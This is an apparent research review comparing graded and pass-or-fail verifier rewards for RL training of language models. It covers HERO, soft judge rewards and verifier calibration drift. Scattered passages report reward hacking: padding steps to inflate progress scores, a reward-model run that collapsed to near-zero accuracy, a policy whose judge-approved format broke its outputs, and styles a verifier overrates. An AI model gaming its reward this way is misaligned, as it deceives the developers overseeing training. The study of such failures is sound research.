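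For graded scores, the safer default is not to divide by each group's standard deviation. However, graded scores often leave only a small gap between right and wrong answers, and without the division that gap stays small. Multiplying all rewards by a constant, or dividing them by the standard deviation of the whole batch, widens the gap without giving every group the same weight.

### Ranking answers when all of them fail

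The lack of a floor also has a benefit, because graded rewards can provide a signal in groups where every answer fails. Sampling more answers per question is only a partial substitute. Bay and Yearick used a Llama model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate how often every answer in a group would get the same binary reward. This happens in 44% of groups of eight and still 17% of groups of 64. In 64 attempts at each problem, the model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never.

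The probability that an answer is right is not an ideal score for ranking wrong answers. A perfect verifier would give them all 0, as a binary reward does, while an imperfect one would rank them by how plausible they look. To reward better wrong answers deliberately, the developer needs to give partial credit.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's progress score, the expected share of steps before the first error, serves this purpose. Suppose their judge reads a failed four-step solution and assigns a probability of 0.1 to "none" (no error), 0.1 to step 2, 0.6 to step 3 and 0.2 to step 4. Then

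progress = 0.1 + 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/4 + 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.575

Another attempt probably goes wrong at the first step, with probabilities of 0.05 for "none", 0.75 for step 1 and 0.2 for step 2. Its progress is 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.10.

Agnihotri and Kapoor use this score in two rewards. The hybrid reward pays 1 if the answer matches the answer key and half the progress score otherwise, so a failed attempt can never earn more than 0.5. The other reward needs no answer key. It replaces the key's verdict with r, the judge's calibrated probability that the answer is right, and pays

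r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

Under the hybrid reward, the two failed attempts earn 0.29 and 0.05. If the other six attempts in the group also earn 0.05, the 0.29 attempt has an advantage of +0.21 without division by the group's standard deviation. Under a binary reward, a single right answer among seven wrong ones would have +0.875. With the division, both would have +2.65, so training would reinforce a solution that fails at step 3 as strongly as the only right answer in a group.

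Failed answers differ enough in progress to provide a signal. The policy's failed answers to hard problems scored 0.51 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Some of that variation is between problems, though, and GRPO uses only the variation within a group of answers to the same problem. During training on those problems with the hybrid reward, 42% to 51% of groups contained no right answer but still received graded rewards.

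To test whether the judge finds real errors, Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed answers and had the original policy complete each one four times from just before the step the judge had flagged and four times from just after it. The completions succeeded 13.3% of the time when started before the flagged step and 6.9% when started after it. For a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% before and 9.7% after. The flagged steps therefore reduced the chance of success.

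This doesn't show that a solution with a higher progress score was closer to being right. The score counts steps, so a trivial opening line earns the same credit as a key insight. The score also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. If the first error is at step 3 of 4, progress is 0.50. Splitting each of the first two steps into three moves the same error to step 7 of 8 and raises progress to 0.75. A policy could exploit this by padding its solutions, although longer failures tended to earn less in the hybrid run.

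### Keeping a reward model within the rule's verdict

Another way to grade failures is to use a reward model alongside a rule-based checker. Tao and colleagues propose HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which ranks answers that pass the checker above those that fail and uses the reward model to rank answers with the same verdict.

The first attempt, a weighted sum of the rule's verdict and the score from the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, did almost no better than the rule alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the rule, the trained policy averaged between 55.9% and 58.7% on four mathematics tests whose answers are easy to check, compared with 58.3% for the rule alone. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers rules often grade incorrectly, the weighted sums gave between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the rule alone.

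Tao and colleagues explain that a weighted sum does not ensure that the reward matches correctness. AceMath-7B-RM's raw scores can differ by several points, while the rule's verdicts differ by only 1. If the raw score and the verdict each get a weight of 0.5, an accepted answer that the reward model scores 1 earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while a rejected answer that it scores 7 earns 0 + 3.5 = 3.5.

Giving the reward model that much influence can make training collapse. In training with the reward model alone on problems that rules check poorly, the average reward score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. Training with the same reward model stayed stable on problems that rules check well.

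HERO instead confines the scores to two separate bands. Within each group, the program puts the accepted and the rejected responses into separate sets and rescales the reward model's scores in each set to run from 0 to 1:

u = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score − lowest score + ε)

The rewards are then

rejected: −α + 2αu

accepted: 1 − β + 2βu

When α and β are both 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected response always receives less than an accepted one, whatever the reward model's scores.

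The table applies this to the coin problem. The string-matching rule wrongly rejects "0.5", and the reward model scores are made up. The advantages are shown before any division.

| Final answer | Rule | Reward model score | HERO reward | HERO advantage | Advantage with the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Accepts | 6 | 0.95 | +0.71 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | Rejects | 5 | 0.05 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
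| 1/4 | Rejects | 2 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| 3/4 | Rejects | −1 | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.25 |

A response that is alone in its set gets the lowest reward in the band, because its score is the lowest in the set. HERO only slightly reduces the harm from the false negative, because training still makes the correct "0.5" less likely. It helps more when the rule gives every response the same verdict. If the reference answer were "50%" and the rule rejected all four responses, the rule alone would give no signal. HERO would give an advantage of +0.04 to "1/2", +0.03 to "0.5", and negative advantages to the two wrong answers.

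The rescaling has the same weakness as GRPO's division, because it stretches the scores in each set to fill the whole band, whether they were seven points apart or a hundredth of a point apart. The narrow band limits the effect. In a group of eight rejected answers, the largest possible advantage is 0.0875, a tenth of the advantage a single right answer gets under the binary reward.

HERO also gives less weight to groups in which the reward model's scores are close together. If σ is the standard deviation of the raw scores in a group and σ̄ is its running average during training, the program multiplies every reward in the group by

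w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^−k(σ − σ̄))

The main text of the paper gives limits of 0.5 and 2 and a slope k of 5. A group with an average spread then has a weight of 1.25. If its spread is 0.5 above the average, the weight is 1.89, and if it is 0.5 below, the weight is 0.61. (The paper's appendix lists limits of 0.4 and 3 and a slope of 6.)

This weighting does the opposite of GRPO's division, which enlarges advantages most where the spread is smallest. The division cancels any factor that multiplies a whole group's rewards, so it would cancel this weighting. It would also cancel the effect of a narrow band in groups where every response has the same verdict. Using HERO as designed therefore means leaving the division out.

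### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions, then trained it on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. The rule could check the answers in the first set but failed on those in the second, and the third set was half of each kind. The easy-to-check score in the table is an average over four tests. The hard-to-check score is an average over HardVerify-Math and about 750 textbook problems, where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

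| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Rule | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| Mixed | Rule | 56.1% | 58.9% |
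| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO had the highest score in every comparison. Its biggest lead on the hard-to-check tests came after training on easy-to-check problems, when it scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% for the rule and 54.6% for the reward model. The sampling error of each hard-to-check average is about 1.7 points, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain this lead, but a repeat of the training run could still give a different result.

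Training on hard-to-check problems gave a much smaller gain, even on tests of the same kind, where HERO scored 56.5%, 2.3 points above the rule. This is probably because the rule rejects many correct answers to these problems, so more of HERO's signal has to come from the reward model's ranking of rejected answers. The selection of problems may also have reduced the gain. Tao and colleagues chose problems on which a generated answer had failed the rule's check, which could include problems that were too hard.

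The pattern was different for a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. On the hard-to-check tests, HERO beat the rule by 6.8 points after training on hard-to-check problems and by 2.3 points after training on easy ones. The best training data for HERO may therefore depend on the model being trained.

A better pass-or-fail verifier accounts for part of HERO's advantage over the rule. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, gave binary verdicts on the easy-to-check training problems, the policy scored 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 57.1% for the rule and 66.3% for HERO. With mixed training problems, the policy scored 63.3% with the same verifier, less than a point below HERO trained on the same mix.

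Tao and colleagues also changed parts of HERO one at a time, training on easy-to-check problems. Grading the rejected answers mattered more than grading the accepted ones, which fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from ranking rejected answers. With graded rewards only for rejected answers, the policy scored 61.4% on easy-to-check problems and 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. The comparison run, which appears to have graded only the accepted answers, scored 59.4% and 62.2%.

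Narrow bands (α = 0.05) worked best when the rule was reliable. On mixed training problems, widths of 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, and bands wider than 0.2 did slightly worse.

Removing the group weights lowered the score from 62.0% to 60.8% on the easy-to-check tests and from 73.2% to 69.4% on HardVerify-Math. The second difference could easily be due to chance, because each policy answered the 250 problems only once and each score has a sampling error of nearly 3 points. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference, with scores of 62.8% on the easy-to-check tests and 71.4% on HardVerify-Math.

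The smaller reward model already ranked answers well in most mixed groups, meaning those with both accepted and rejected answers. Tao and colleagues computed its AUROC within each group from one training step, using the rule's verdicts as labels. The median was 0.92 and the mean 0.79, but 13.7% of groups had an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to random. The test only works on mixed groups, so it can't measure how well the reward model ranks a group in which every answer fails.

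## Training runs that compare graded and pass-or-fail rewards

HERO combines a rule with a reward model, so its results don't isolate the effect of grading. A cleaner experiment uses the same judge to train two copies of a policy, one on the judge's score and the other on its pass-or-fail verdict. Su and colleagues did this with exam questions, another study with mathematics and code, and a third with safety. Other experiments test whether a graded judge can replace an answer key or usefully supplement it.

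### One judge, read two ways

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 college exam questions and tested it on 6,000 others. The reference answers average about four words. The verifier receives the reference answer and only the last line of the response. The reward is either the verifier's sampled verdict (binary) or the probability it assigns to a pass (soft).

The training runs used two verifiers and three training algorithms. The verifiers were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, and RM-7B, a smaller model trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. Among the algorithms, REINFORCE multiplies each response's update by its reward, RLOO first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. The policy scored 15.0% before training.

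| Algorithm | Rule | 72B judge, binary | 72B judge, soft | RM-7B, binary | RM-7B, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 26.6% | 30.3% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 30.3% |

The soft reward did better in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 points, though the paper's text gives a narrower range of 2.2 to 5.0. With 6,000 test questions, each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, which could explain the smallest gain but not the largest. Su and colleagues report only one score per setting, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

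The soft reward also helped two other starting models under RLOO. It added 0.8 and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2.1 and 4.8 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B, from a different model family. The gain was largest in some of the less technical subjects. With RM-7B and REINFORCE, it reached 7.2 points in the humanities, but the test has only about 300 humanities questions, so each of those scores has a sampling error of nearly 3 points.

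The soft reward probably produced the gains because it is less noisy, and the mathematics results fit this explanation. On 9,000 school mathematics questions, the soft reward changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points in either direction across six comparisons. In a sample of 3,000 scores from training on MATH problems, 91% were within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so sampling a verdict added little noise. Su and colleagues do not report how the scores were distributed for the exam questions, where the gains occurred.

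A weakness of the test is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both graded the final answers and supplied the training rewards, directly or through RM-7B, for every policy trained with a model judge. It agreed with human graders on 92.9% of 500 answers. Its grading errors probably raise the scores of policies trained with model judges relative to those trained with the rule, but there is no obvious reason they would favour soft rewards over binary ones.

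### What the preprint adds

The advantage of soft rewards looks less general in an earlier preprint of the same paper. There, Su and colleagues also trained with REINFORCE++, which standardizes rewards over the whole batch. With the 72B judge, the binary reward gave 30.3% on the exam questions and the soft reward gave 28.8%. With RM-7B, the scores were 29.1% and 29.0%, respectively. The published table replaces these runs with GRPO runs. When the REINFORCE++ runs are included, the soft reward won six of eight comparisons, and the best binary score was within a point of the best soft score.

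In the preprint, the reward based on shared words, which needs no model, did worse than a pass-or-fail rule under every algorithm, by 3.6 to 9.7 points on the exam questions. Extra words lower this score even when the answer is right, so the finer scale mostly adds error.

The published paper and the preprint describe two other results differently. RM-7B beat the rule by 10.4 points on NaturalReasoning and 10.1 on WebInstruct, two collections of questions with longer answers. The published paper presents these as results for soft rewards, but the preprint gives the same RLOO figures for binary rewards. The preprint also reports using binary rewards in an experiment that increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 exam questions. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with RM-7B and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. Whichever reward they used, both experiments show that a model judge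 worked better than a rule, but neither compares soft rewards with binary ones.

### A judge whose scores were too low

Su and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge without training it for the job. With its soft scores as rewards, the policy reached 27.1% accuracy under GRPO, level with the result from the 72B judge. The policy ended below its starting accuracy under REINFORCE (10.9%) and RLOO (0.3%).

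Su and colleagues attribute the failures to underconfidence. A small judge may give correct responses very low probabilities even when its yes-or-no verdicts are accurate. For example, it might score right and wrong answers 0.9 and 0.1 on one question, but 0.02 and 0.01 on another. It ranks the answers correctly both times, but the second gap is 80 times smaller, so without normalization the second question hardly affects training. GRPO gives both questions the same weight by dividing by each group's standard deviation. This division lets training use a correct ranking even when the scores are badly scaled, but it can also magnify noise among equally good answers.

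Scaling probably isn't the whole explanation. According to the preprint, its REINFORCE and RLOO runs already divided rewards by the batch's standard deviation. If the untuned judge's runs did the same, this would have corrected scores that were uniformly too low, but not scores that were too low on only some questions. A weak signal should also leave accuracy near its starting level, so the fall to 0.3% suggests that training reinforced wrong answers. GRPO also learned from eight responses per question, while the other algorithms learned from four.

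Su and colleagues do not report training on the exam questions with the same judge's binary verdicts or with its scores after Platt scaling, either of which would help separate these causes. They instead trained a model of the same size to judge, which gave at least 30.0% under all three algorithms. A developer can check for the problem before training, with little compute, by comparing the average scores of right and wrong answers within each question.

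### Four rewards from the same probability

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compares several ways to turn one probability into a reward. The policy is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the judge is DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger model. The judge reads a response and estimates the probability p that it wrote the response itself. Although p isn't a probability of correctness, it is closely related to correctness. On GSM8K, 23% of the responses in the lowest tenth of p were correct, compared with 97% in the highest tenth.

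In a pilot, the researchers trained the policy with four functions of p and kept everything else the same. Each run lasted 374 updates on either GSM8K or KodCode, a set of Python problems. The table shows the gain in percentage points on about 300 validation problems from each set.

| Reward | Formula | GSM8K | KodCode | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | log p | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
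| Log-odds | log(p/(1 − p)) | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability | p | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Binary verdict | 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The pilot doesn't show whether the plain probability is a better reward than the verdict. Their mean gains differ by 1.7 points, each mean has a standard error of about 2 points, and the verdict did better on KodCode. The evidence that the log probability beats the verdict is stronger, with a lead of 6 points, but it comes from a single seed (one random starting point for training), and the researchers counted the better of two checkpoints for each reward.

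Taking the logarithm spreads out the low scores, which helps separate bad responses from very bad ones when a weak policy gets mostly low scores. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10 differ by 0.09, but their logarithms differ by 2.3. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90 differ by 0.40, and their logarithms by 0.59. GRPO's division cancels any overall change of scale but not this change in spacing. The logarithm also has no lower limit as p approaches 0, so a judge that is confidently wrong can give a good response an extremely low reward. The researchers therefore kept p at or above one in a million.

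For a calibrated score, theory favours the plain probability or a linear function of it. On GSM8K the score was far from calibrated, with p averaging 37 percentage points below the share of right answers in the main experiments. But on KodCode p was only 2 points too high on average and the logarithm still did better, so miscalibration doesn't fully explain the logarithm's advantage.

### Rounding a safety judge's probability

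The third same-judge comparison concerns harmful responses instead of wrong answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability without writing any text. On harmful prompts, the graded reward is 1 minus the probability that the response helps someone cause harm. The rounded reward is 1 if that probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On harmless prompts, both versions use the same graded penalty for refusing.

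Lee and colleagues measured how often the policy wrote harmful responses that Jev confidently passed as safe. They used a separate model, Qwen3Guard, to identify harmful responses, and compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. With Jev's probability as the reward, the rate fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The runs used a Llama policy and a Qwen policy, with several variations of the reward. With the rounded reward, which they tested only on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose significantly in both runs.

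A likely reason is that rounding removes the signal once every response in a group is below the cutoff. If one response has a 0.40 probability of being harmful and seven have 0.01, rounding scores all eight as equally safe, but training with the graded reward still makes the first one less likely. There were only two rounded runs, but this is the clearest sign that rounding can make a training run fail, not just slow it down.

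A graded reward still can't correct errors that the judge makes with full confidence. In a set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones. Lee and colleagues also report that on HarmBench, a standard safety test, the share of harmful prompts that led to harmful behaviour fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. That result comes from runs that added a reward for helpfulness, so it doesn't measure the effect of grading alone.

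### Replacing the answer key

Without an answer key, training has to rely on a model judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how much worse training works when the reward comes from a judge that never sees the reference answer instead of from the answer key. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 MATH problems and changed only the reward between runs. They used two calibrated judges, the decision model and the token-probability judge.

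They also trained a policy on a random reward, which is 1 or 0 by coin toss regardless of the response. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, so to show that a judge is useful, training with it has to produce a larger gain over the starting model than training with the random reward does.

| Reward | MATH500 after 50 steps | MATH500 after 100 steps | Average response length after 100 steps |
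|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | 72.2% | 837 tokens |
| Random | 71.2% | 72.8% | 863 tokens |
| Token-probability judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | 856 tokens |
| Decision model | 73.9% | 76.8% | 1,056 tokens |
| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% | 1,049 tokens |

The random reward had no clear effect. After training with it, the policy solved 25 problems that it had failed in all four attempts before training, but no longer solved 22 that it had previously solved. With the decision model it gained 31 and lost 15, and with the answer key it gained 32 and lost 12. The decision model's lead of 4.0 points over the random reward has a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.1, so training on its scores did improve the policy.

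Training with the decision model's rewards also nearly matched training with the answer key. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better for the decision model. Gains with the decision model were largest on the hardest MATH500 problems, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. The policy wrote longer solutions with both rewards, which suggests that it learned something similar from each.

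The experiment doesn't settle which judge trains a better policy. The decision model was behind the token-probability judge after 50 steps but finished 1.3 points ahead, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each reward with only one seed, so the interval reflects the choice of test problems and sampled answers, not variation between training runs. Testing the same checkpoint twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%, a difference of 0.95 points.

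The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because both judges gave graded rewards and no policy was trained on the decision model's rounded verdicts. The decision model has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and much of the benefit may come from training a weak model on a strong model's judgments. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

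*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* includes a similar comparison with three seeds per reward. The graded reward was the log probability DeepSeek V4 Flash gave to "yes" when asked, without a reference, whether a response was correct. The pass-or-fail reward came from each data set's own checker. The graded reward did better on the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA (71.7% against 69.0%) and worse on GSM8K (68.9% against 71.9%). On KodCode, the checker led by 1.3 points, which was less than the variation between seeds.

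The task in the fourth data set, Spider, is to write database queries. Two of the graded runs reached 61.5% and 60.3%, close to the checker's average of 59.0%, but the third scored 0%. In that run, the policy began adding explanation around its queries, which the test program doesn't accept, and the judge kept approving most of these responses. A pass-or-fail checker that enforces the format would have prevented this. On CommonsenseQA, however, two of the three policies trained with the checker stopped reasoning and wrote only a letter. In one of those runs, the four answers to a question almost always agreed, so most groups of answers gave no training signal.

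### Adding a graded score to the key

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their hybrid reward, which combines the answer key with partial credit for failed attempts, on the 1,758 training problems that the starting model solved at most three times out of eight. They trained one policy with the answer key alone, one with the hybrid reward, and one with the decision model alone, each for 50 steps.

| Reward | MATH500 after 25 steps | MATH500 after 50 steps | Hardest MATH500 level after 50 steps | Time per step |
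|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 75.0% | 75.3% | 50.6% | about 4 minutes |
| Key plus partial credit | 71.9% | 75.7% | 52.1% | about 8 minutes |
| Decision model alone | 72.3% | 74.1% | 48.9% | about 13.5 minutes |

Partial credit made no clear difference compared with using the answer key alone. It scored 0.4 points higher, with an interval from −1.3 to +2.1, and after 25 steps it was 3.1 points behind. On the training problems, the policy with partial credit was right 21.6% of the time over the last ten steps, compared with 23.0% for the key alone. Partial credit gave the only significant gain over the starting model on the AIME problems, 2.7 points, but its lead over the key there was not significant.

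The decision model alone was 1.2 points behind the key, which is also within the uncertainty. Its scores were too high on these problems. Right answers got an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with 1 for the key. Agnihotri and Kapoor used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't widen small gaps like this one, which may explain why the policy was still at its starting accuracy after 25 steps.

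Kwok and colleagues also added a graded score to an answer check. They trained Qwen3-8B on MATH with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per problem, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the responses' reasoning in pairs. They standardized the resulting scores within each group, multiplied them by 0.1 and added them to the usual reward for correctness and format. The weighted scores of two responses in a group can differ by at most about 0.57, so a wrong answer can't receive a higher total reward than a right one with the same format reward.

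Adding a graded score to a pass-or-fail reward made training about 1.1 times as sample-efficient, averaged over three seeds, so the policy needed roughly 10% fewer steps to reach a given accuracy. This result doesn't measure the effect of replacing the pass-or-fail reward with the graded score. Kwok and colleagues used the same kind of score to give credit for progress at every step of a simulated robot task. This made training 1.8 times as efficient and raised final success from 69% to 76%.

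Both mathematics experiments found much smaller gains than HERO did on its hard-to-check tests. HERO's rule-based checker rejected many correct answers, so its reward model could correct these mistakes as well as rank failed answers. MATH answers are easier to check, so a graded score can add less.

### Counting the cost of the signal

Training in 10% fewer steps saves compute only if judging adds less than about 10% to the compute for each step. Kwok and colleagues' method needs at least 29 comparisons for a group of 16 responses, or more than 1,800 for a batch of 64 groups, and each comparison involves two full reasoning traces. Agnihotri and Kapoor's partial credit doubled the time per step, so a run using only the answer key could have completed about 100 steps in the time the partial-credit run took to complete 50.

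In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in a project with 1,668 training runs. They estimated the chance of success at five points in each solution by sampling four continuations from each point and checking the answers. Their graded reward credits each part of the solution according to how much it raised or lowered that chance. The comparison reward is a pass-or-fail check of the final answer.

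Whether the graded reward did better than the pass-or-fail reward depended on what was held equal between the runs. The table shows how far ahead or behind the graded reward was in training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems.

| Held equal | Graded reward compared with pass-or-fail |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points ahead |
| Training time | 7.8 points behind |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points behind |

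The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same token budget, the pass-or-fail run made 584 updates and the graded run made 50. The difference in time was smaller, because the program generates and checks the continuations but doesn't train on them. Each graded update took almost four times as long as a pass-or-fail one.

Using one continuation per point instead of four narrowed the graded reward's gap but did not close it. The graded reward was still 6.8 points behind the pass-or-fail reward at equal tokens and 2.2 points behind at equal training time, and it was behind in all 12 seeds. None of the four variants of step-by-step reward that Singh and colleagues tested beat the pass-or-fail reward at equal training time.

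Giving the graded reward more influence didn't help either. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, giving it a small weight made no meaningful difference, and giving it a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. During the large-weight runs, the graded reward's updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy, even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. A developer therefore can't rely on a quick test of update directions to show that a reward is safe to optimise.

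Singh and colleagues got better results by using a probability to choose the training problems. A small predictor estimated the policy's success rate on 24 candidate problems, and the policy trained on two chosen at random and the six with estimates closest to one half, where a mix of right and wrong answers is most likely. At equal training time, this raised accuracy by 1.0 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These gains are small, and doubling the initial learning rate came within half a point of them, but scoring the candidates didn't require generating any extra text.

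These losses don't apply directly to a judge that reads a response once, which generates no tokens but still takes time to read. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, scoring took up about 43% of each step, so a run with an answer key could have made about 1.75 times as many updates in the same time. Running the judge while the policy generates its next batch would reduce the delay but not the computation. If there is no answer key, the fair comparison is with other judges, and rounding a judge's score to a pass-or-fail verdict saves no computation.

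### Differences between the experiments

These studies vary so much in design that their gains can't be averaged into one estimate of what grading is worth.

| Training task | What changed between runs | Does the graded judge use a reference? | Seeds per reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | One judge's score or its sampled verdict | Yes | One score reported | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B |
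| Grade-school mathematics and Python (pilot) | Four rewards from one judge's probability | No | 1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Safety | One judge's probability or its rounded value | No | 2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| MATH, with the decision model | Judge's score, answer key or random reward | No | 1 | Qwen3-1.7B |
| MATH, with paired comparisons | Answer check with or without a graded score | No | 3 | Qwen3-8B |
| MATH, with sampled continuations | Answer check with or without credit for steps | Yes | 5 to 12 in the main tests | Mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B |

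Only the studies in the first three rows use the same judge for both rewards. In the others, the graded reward also uses new information or drops the answer key, so we can't tell whether the finer scale caused any difference in accuracy. Graded rewards mostly do better in the same-judge studies, but those studies use different pass-or-fail rewards. The exam experiment compares the score with a sampled verdict, while the pilot and the safety study round the score at 0.5, which also changes the average reward. The exam results may not apply to judges without a reference answer, whose middling scores are harder to interpret.

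Most of the gaps between graded and pass-or-fail rewards are no larger than 4 points, the highest standard deviation between seeds in the main experiments of *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, excluding the Spider runs that included the 0% result. The consistent direction of Su and colleagues' published results across algorithms and judges is therefore better evidence than any one of their gains, although the REINFORCE++ runs in the preprint weaken it.

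Most of the policies are Qwen models, but this matters less when both runs use the same judge. If a Qwen model improves under almost any reward, both runs should benefit and the difference between them should remain. But a judge may work less well on another family's responses. Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on mathematics with RM-7B, a judge that had learned from a Qwen policy's responses. The soft reward limited the damage from this unsuitable judge, giving 40.6% compared with 23.1% for the binary reward, but a simple rule gave 49.3%.

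None of these studies trains one policy on a judge's calibrated, reference-free correctness score and another on the same judge's score rounded to pass or fail, with several seeds for each. Adding one more reward and a few repeated runs to Agnihotri and Kapoor's setup would be enough to make that comparison.

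## Watching the verifier during training

A verifier's calibration holds for a particular set of responses. Each training update changes what the policy writes, so the verifier's scores can stop matching the share of correct responses even if the verifier never changes. Training also makes high-scoring responses more common, including some that score highly only because the verifier overrates them.

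*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, warns that optimising a policy against a verifier can invalidate the verifier's original calibration. For example, suppose that 100 responses score 0.9 before training. Ninety are correct solutions in an ordinary style, and ten are wrong solutions in a style that the verifier overrates. The score is calibrated because 90% of the responses are correct. But other ordinary solutions score lower, while the overrated style gets 0.9 every time, so training makes that style more common. Once it accounts for half of the responses that score 0.9, only 50% of those responses are correct and the score is no longer calibrated.

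Scores can also drift for more benign reasons, which need different fixes. A developer can often identify the cause by looking at how the scores of right and wrong responses change.

### Harder problems

The simplest cause of drift is a change in how often the policy is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their decision model on answers of which 36% were correct. In their run on hard problems, the policy got only 17% right, but the calibrated scores averaged 0.28.

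The ECE in this run was 0.11, the same as the difference between the average score and the accuracy. The two can be equal only if no bin has scores that are too low, so the scores must have been too high across almost the whole scale. They still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so refitting the two Platt parameters should remove much of the error. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about a hundred labelled hard answers for this, but they have not tested it.

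The average rewards in this run, 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, include partial credit for steps, so they are not probabilities of being right. With 17% of answers correct, the rewards average 0.17 × 0.73 + 0.83 × 0.41 = 0.46, while the probabilities average only 0.28, and the remaining 0.18 is step credit. A developer who combines step credit with the probabilities should log them separately, since the total can't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

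Rounding the probabilities would not have helped much. At a pass mark of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers were so common that only about 58% of the accepted answers were right.

On the full set of training problems, the scores were slightly too low instead. The change in success rate may explain both errors. The starting policy failed all eight attempts on 15% of those problems, while 57% of the groups during training were entirely right or entirely wrong. That suggests about 40% of the groups were entirely right, and so the policy's accuracy was above the 36% in the calibration data. A verifier calibrated on that data would tend to score too low on the full set and too high on the hard problems.

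This kind of drift shows up as a gap between average score and accuracy that changes with problem difficulty, while the verifier still ranks answers well. A developer who switches to harder problems partway through training should expect it. Process reward models that estimate eventual success can drift in the opposite direction. Their labels reflect the policy that wrote the continuations, as Qiao and colleagues point out, so the scores become too low if the policy being trained becomes better than that one.

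### More convincing mistakes

A better policy also makes mistakes that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers on solutions from 15 models and found that verifiers reject fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model writes them. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

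A verifier's accuracy can vary greatly with the model it checks and the difficulty of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of one model's wrong answers but only 17% of a much stronger model's. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. These figures compare different models, and a single training run usually changes a policy much less. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

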